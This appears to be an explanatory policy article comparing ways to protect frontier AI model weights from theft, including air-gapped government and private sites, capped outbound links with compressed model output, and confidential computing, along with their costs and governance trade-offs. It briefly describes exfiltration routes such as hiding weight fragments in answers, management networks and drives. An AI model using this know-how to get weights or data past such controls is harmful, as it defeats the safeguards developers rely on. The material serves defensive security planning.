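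Approved transfers are another way out, because staff may need to send a model's reports to a less classified network or release software it has written. The outbound checks are designed to catch secrets, so they would probably miss a well-hidden flaw in a long program. Once the program runs on an internet-connected machine, the air gap no longer limits what it can do. An agency can reduce this risk by having independent programmers test the code on the less classified network before anyone uses it, or by refusing to export model-written code.

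## Isolating a developer's own models: full and partial designs

A developer could keep a model behind an air gap while training and testing it, but not while selling it to the public, because customers have to reach it over the internet. Full isolation therefore suits models that a developer uses only internally. Public services can instead use two partial measures, an outbound link too narrow to carry the weights and chips that keep the weights encrypted until they are used. Anthropic tested prototypes for working behind an air gap in 2026, but no developer has publicly claimed to keep the weights of its best models on a fully isolated network.

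### Which stages could be isolated

Research is the hardest stage to isolate. Researchers change their code and rerun it many times a day, and they rely on papers and software from the internet. Their ideas would be very valuable to a thief, unlike most of the small models they train along the way. According to RAND, those ideas are spread across source code, documents, messages, experiments and people's heads. To protect them, a developer would have to move its whole research office behind the air gap.

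The final training run is easier to isolate because data goes in at the start and little besides logs and measurements has to come out before the end.

A finished but unreleased model is the easiest to isolate if only a small team is testing it, but developers increasingly use such models to write code and run experiments. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their SL5 draft mainly for a company close to automating its AI research entirely. They expect such a company to gain more from using its best models internally than from selling them. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues for securing internal models first. It rates frontier companies' security at roughly SL3, which should stop criminals but not states.

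A developer cannot fully air-gap a model that it sells to the public. It could keep its strongest model inside the air gap and sell a weaker one trained on the stronger model's answers. Theft of the public model would then do less damage, but the developer would give up the income from selling its best model.

### A private air-gapped site

A government classified region already has the buildings, guards and networks. But no public rule clearly allows a developer to keep commercial weights there, the developer's non-citizen engineers couldn't log in, and the region might not have enough chips.

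A developer could build its own site instead. Thiergart and colleagues describe a two-layer design. Staff work on an outer network, which has no connection to the internet but can link secure offices in several cities. Inside it are "Weight Enclaves", which hold the most valuable models and the machines that train and run them.

Nobody may write code interactively in an enclave. An engineer who finds a bug in the training program has to fix it on the outer network, have the fix tested and signed, and then send it into the enclave. Work is faster on the outer network, and AI models can run their experiments there on confined machines.

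Each enclave has to fit in one building, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Data that exceeds an enclave's outbound limit has to travel on encrypted drives. These restrictions would rule out most training across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some reinforcement learning could work if sites exchanged updates by courier once a day.

Only people with the highest of five levels of private vetting could enter the secure areas unescorted, and they would always have to enter in pairs. New data would wait in a separate area while software checked it for material designed to corrupt a model. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available checks would not catch a sophisticated attacker.

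Private buyers can already get a small air-gapped cloud from Oracle, which markets its Isolated Region to banks and hospitals as well as armed forces. Protecting a frontier model from a state would take far more, and the usual commercial rules offer little guidance. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing standards don't adequately cover the checkpoints saved during training and, outside classified sites, rarely require enough protection against stray signals.

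The best public evidence on how this would affect research comes from Anthropic. Its *Previous goals* describes a February 2026 plan to simulate isolated networks at very small scale, with "green lines" for limited remote access. In May, the company said early discussions had left it "skeptical" that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, and it moved resources to more ordinary security work.

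By October, Anthropic had built prototypes and run workloads in them to test how much they reduced productivity. It has not published that figure, and it did not focus on matching physical security. It plans to run some models in "isolated environments" soon, but doesn't say whether those will have a full air gap.

### Capping the outbound link

A capped link limits how much data can leave, whatever the data is. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the basic argument that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, an attacker can't have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the network, however clever the attack. The defender can therefore enforce the limit by counting bits, without having to recognize stolen weights.

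Anthropic already uses a milder version. Its *Activating ASL-3 Protections* announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025. These controls restrict outgoing traffic and let security systems block unusual flows. Anthropic hoped eventually to set the limits low enough that a thief would probably be caught before getting the weights out.

A cap is difficult to set because it also has to let the model's answers through. The table shows how long a theft would take if a thief took over the whole link, assuming a one-terabyte model, a small copy one-tenth that size, and 4 bytes per token of plain text.

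| Model's output | Data leaving per day | Time to steal the full model | Time to steal a small copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens a day, plain text | 4 GB | 250 days | 25 days |
| 1 billion tokens a day, compressed | 12.5 MB | 219 years | 22 years |
| 1 trillion tokens a day, plain text | 4 TB | 6 hours | 36 minutes |
| 1 trillion tokens a day, compressed | 12.5 GB | 80 days | 8 days |

A billion tokens a day might be enough for a developer's own staff. With compression, that traffic would total 4.6 gigabytes a year, less than a tenth of RAND's limit for SL4, so a cap would protect the model very well. A popular public service would produce about 90 times RAND's limit even with compression.

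The compressed rows use 0.1 bits per token, an optimistic guess by Ryan Greenblatt in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. His method runs a copy of a weaker model, whose theft the developer could accept, on each side of the link. The strong model writes an answer inside the protected data centre, and the weaker model there predicts each token. The link carries only the information needed to correct those predictions. A token to which the weaker model gave probability *p* takes about log₂(1/*p*) bits, which is 1 bit at 50 percent and about 0.015 bits at 99 percent. The copy outside uses these corrections to rebuild the exact answer and sends it to the customer.

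Developers can reduce the traffic further by keeping the model's intermediate reasoning inside, or by putting researchers in a neighbouring data centre so that their heavy use never reaches the outside link. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests having the most capable models send only very short answers to a weaker model, which then writes the full reply.

Greenblatt gave his proposal about a 25 percent chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break into the building. He gave a 60 percent chance that limiting uploads would at least be a useful line of defence. He isn't a security expert and none had reviewed the post, so these are informed guesses.

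The cap has to cover every route out. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* notes that thieves can also use the separate networks through which staff manage the machines. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) suggests also limiting transfers between machines inside the data centre.

A thief could also hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the model's outputs for this and letting a message out only if it matches a request that came in. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether answers came from a particular set of weights. Its purpose is to detect tampering, but a similar check could make it harder to smuggle weights out.

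Even a perfect cap wouldn't stop an intruder from using the model where it is. Someone who controlled the servers could ask it to plan a cyberattack, and the answer would fit easily through the link.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is designed to hide the weights from the people who run the servers. An accelerator that supports it has a secret key installed at the factory. When the accelerator starts, it records which software it is running and signs the record with that key. The developer checks the record before sending a second key, which decrypts the weights. Decryption happens inside the accelerator, so an administrator looking at the rest of the server sees only encrypted data.

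This would be especially useful in a government region, where the agency's and cloud provider's staff control the machines. It also works for a public service, because the servers can stay connected to the internet. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, and RAND requires it from SL4 upward. In mid-2024, however, it was not ready for everyday use.

In a 2026 draft, Thiergart and colleagues identified important gaps in current products. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators still depend on the server's main processor to isolate their memory and verify their code, and commercial products don't claim to withstand physical attacks. Even if these problems were fixed, an attacker might leak weights by combining several operations that are each allowed. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, removes the dependence on the main processor, but chipmakers take years to develop new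 security features.

Microsoft announced confidential virtual machines for every US classification level in March 2026. They use SEV-SNP, a technology in AMD's server processors that encrypts a virtual machine's memory but not GPU memory, which holds a large model's weights while the model runs. Microsoft announced the H200 GPUs in its classified clouds separately and doesn't appear to have announced a confidential mode for them there. An agency could use these virtual machines to protect documents or encryption keys, but it shouldn't assume they protect a frontier model.

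### Comparing the four designs

The ratings below are judgements, since nobody has published a test of all four designs against the same attackers.

| Design | Protection against theft | Effect on research speed | Cost | Public service? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government classified region | Strong against outsiders, but the agency and provider control the machines | Severe, with cleared citizens only | Rent, plus clearances and secure offices | No |
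| Private air-gapped site | Potentially the strongest | Severe, but non-citizens can work there | Very high | No |
| Capped outbound link | Strong against network theft, weak against drives and misuse in place | Moderate, mostly for work with large outputs | Low to moderate | Only if the output is small enough |
| Confidential computing | Strong against administrators, weak against physical attack | Moderate, because only approved code can run | Moderate, if suitable chips exist | Yes |

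A developer can combine these designs, as Thiergart and colleagues do with the last three. For a developer that can't yet build an isolated site, a cap around its unreleased models looks like the best value, because it works with existing chips and doesn't require all staff to work in a secure facility.

### Who has proposed what

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called for fully air-gapped data centres with military-grade physical security in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought companies would need the government's help to reach that level. RAND likewise concluded in a report that year that SL5 would probably require help from the national security agencies.

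Nevo turned this into a programme with three steps:

1. The government studies whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, including whether it could convert existing sites.
2. It builds small pilot sites that run finished models but don't pretrain new ones.
3. It builds full-scale sites with industry, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

The government would own the full-scale sites, and public-private partnerships would run them, much as they run the Energy Department's national laboratories. In an emergency, the pilot sites could also house a model that turned out to be dangerous only after training.

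The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025 called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres and wider use of classified computing by agencies. Those data centres were intended for military and intelligence work, so the plan did not commit the government to protecting companies' commercial models.

The SL5 Task Force, which published Thiergart and colleagues' draft, wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. Security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, though they and their companies don't necessarily endorse all of it. In October 2026 Anthropic added the physical security of its data centres to its public goals for July 2027, but it did not promise to build an air-gapped site.

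Official plans are vaguer. NIST's draft guide to AI data-centre security recommends "sometimes physical air-gapping" as one way to protect training data, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, but outsiders can't tell whether those include isolation.

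### The cost of moving more slowly

A developer that isolates its research may fall behind rivals that don't. Suppose it leads by six months and isolation slows its research by 10 percent, or 1.2 months of progress a year. If a theft would wipe out the entire lead, isolation has a net benefit only if it cuts the yearly chance of theft by more than 20 percentage points (1.2 ÷ 6). A developer whose yearly risk of theft was only 10 percent without isolation would lose more from the slowdown than it could save by preventing theft.

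These invented figures show why a company might have good commercial reasons to refuse to isolate its research. The calculation leaves out the harm a stolen model could do to everyone else. Nevo argues that companies bear only a fraction of the harm, and that a company that invested heavily in security would be at a disadvantage if its competitors did not. A rule or agreement covering all the leading developers would reduce that disadvantage, though not against foreign competitors.

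Nevo also proposes developing the tools now and deciding later whether to use them, which need not slow anyone's research before then. This is sensible preparation, but the objection that isolation slows research would still apply once a developer switched. The switch would probably come when AI was speeding up research dramatically, so each month of delay would mean more lost progress than it would today.

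### Dependence on the state

A developer that kept its best model in a government-owned site would need the government's permission to reach it. The Defense Department's break with Anthropic shows how quickly relations between a developer and the government can turn hostile. Anthropic could keep selling Claude to other customers during the dispute because it still held the weights and could run them in commercial data centres.

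A private site avoids most of this problem, since the developer approves the site and vets the staff itself. But private vetting may be too weak, and Thiergart and colleagues note that some of the best tools, such as encryptors certified by the NSA, are available only to the government and its contractors. A developer could accept government help with vetting and tools while still owning the building and the weights. The government would still have some leverage, but it couldn't simply lock the developer out.

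### Outside scrutiny and concentrated control

Isolation also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a model is safe. Independent researchers can test a public model over the internet, but they may not even know that an isolated one exists.

The developer could bring evaluators inside the air gap. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators and plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support their access, funding and independence. A long written report takes up less than a megabyte, which is small enough to move across the air gap, but someone must approve its release, and a developer could call an embarrassing result a security risk. Evaluators would need the right to report serious dangers to someone outside the company, agreed before they enter.

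A related worry is that a few executives or officials could control a very powerful model that nobody else could use or examine. Leaving the weights easy to steal would be a poor remedy, because the most likely thieves are hostile states and criminals. Thiergart and colleagues would require two authorized people to approve important operations on the weights. That would stop a rogue engineer, but not a chief executive whose subordinates are the two approvers. Requiring one approval from someone the chief executive can't dismiss would be a stronger check.
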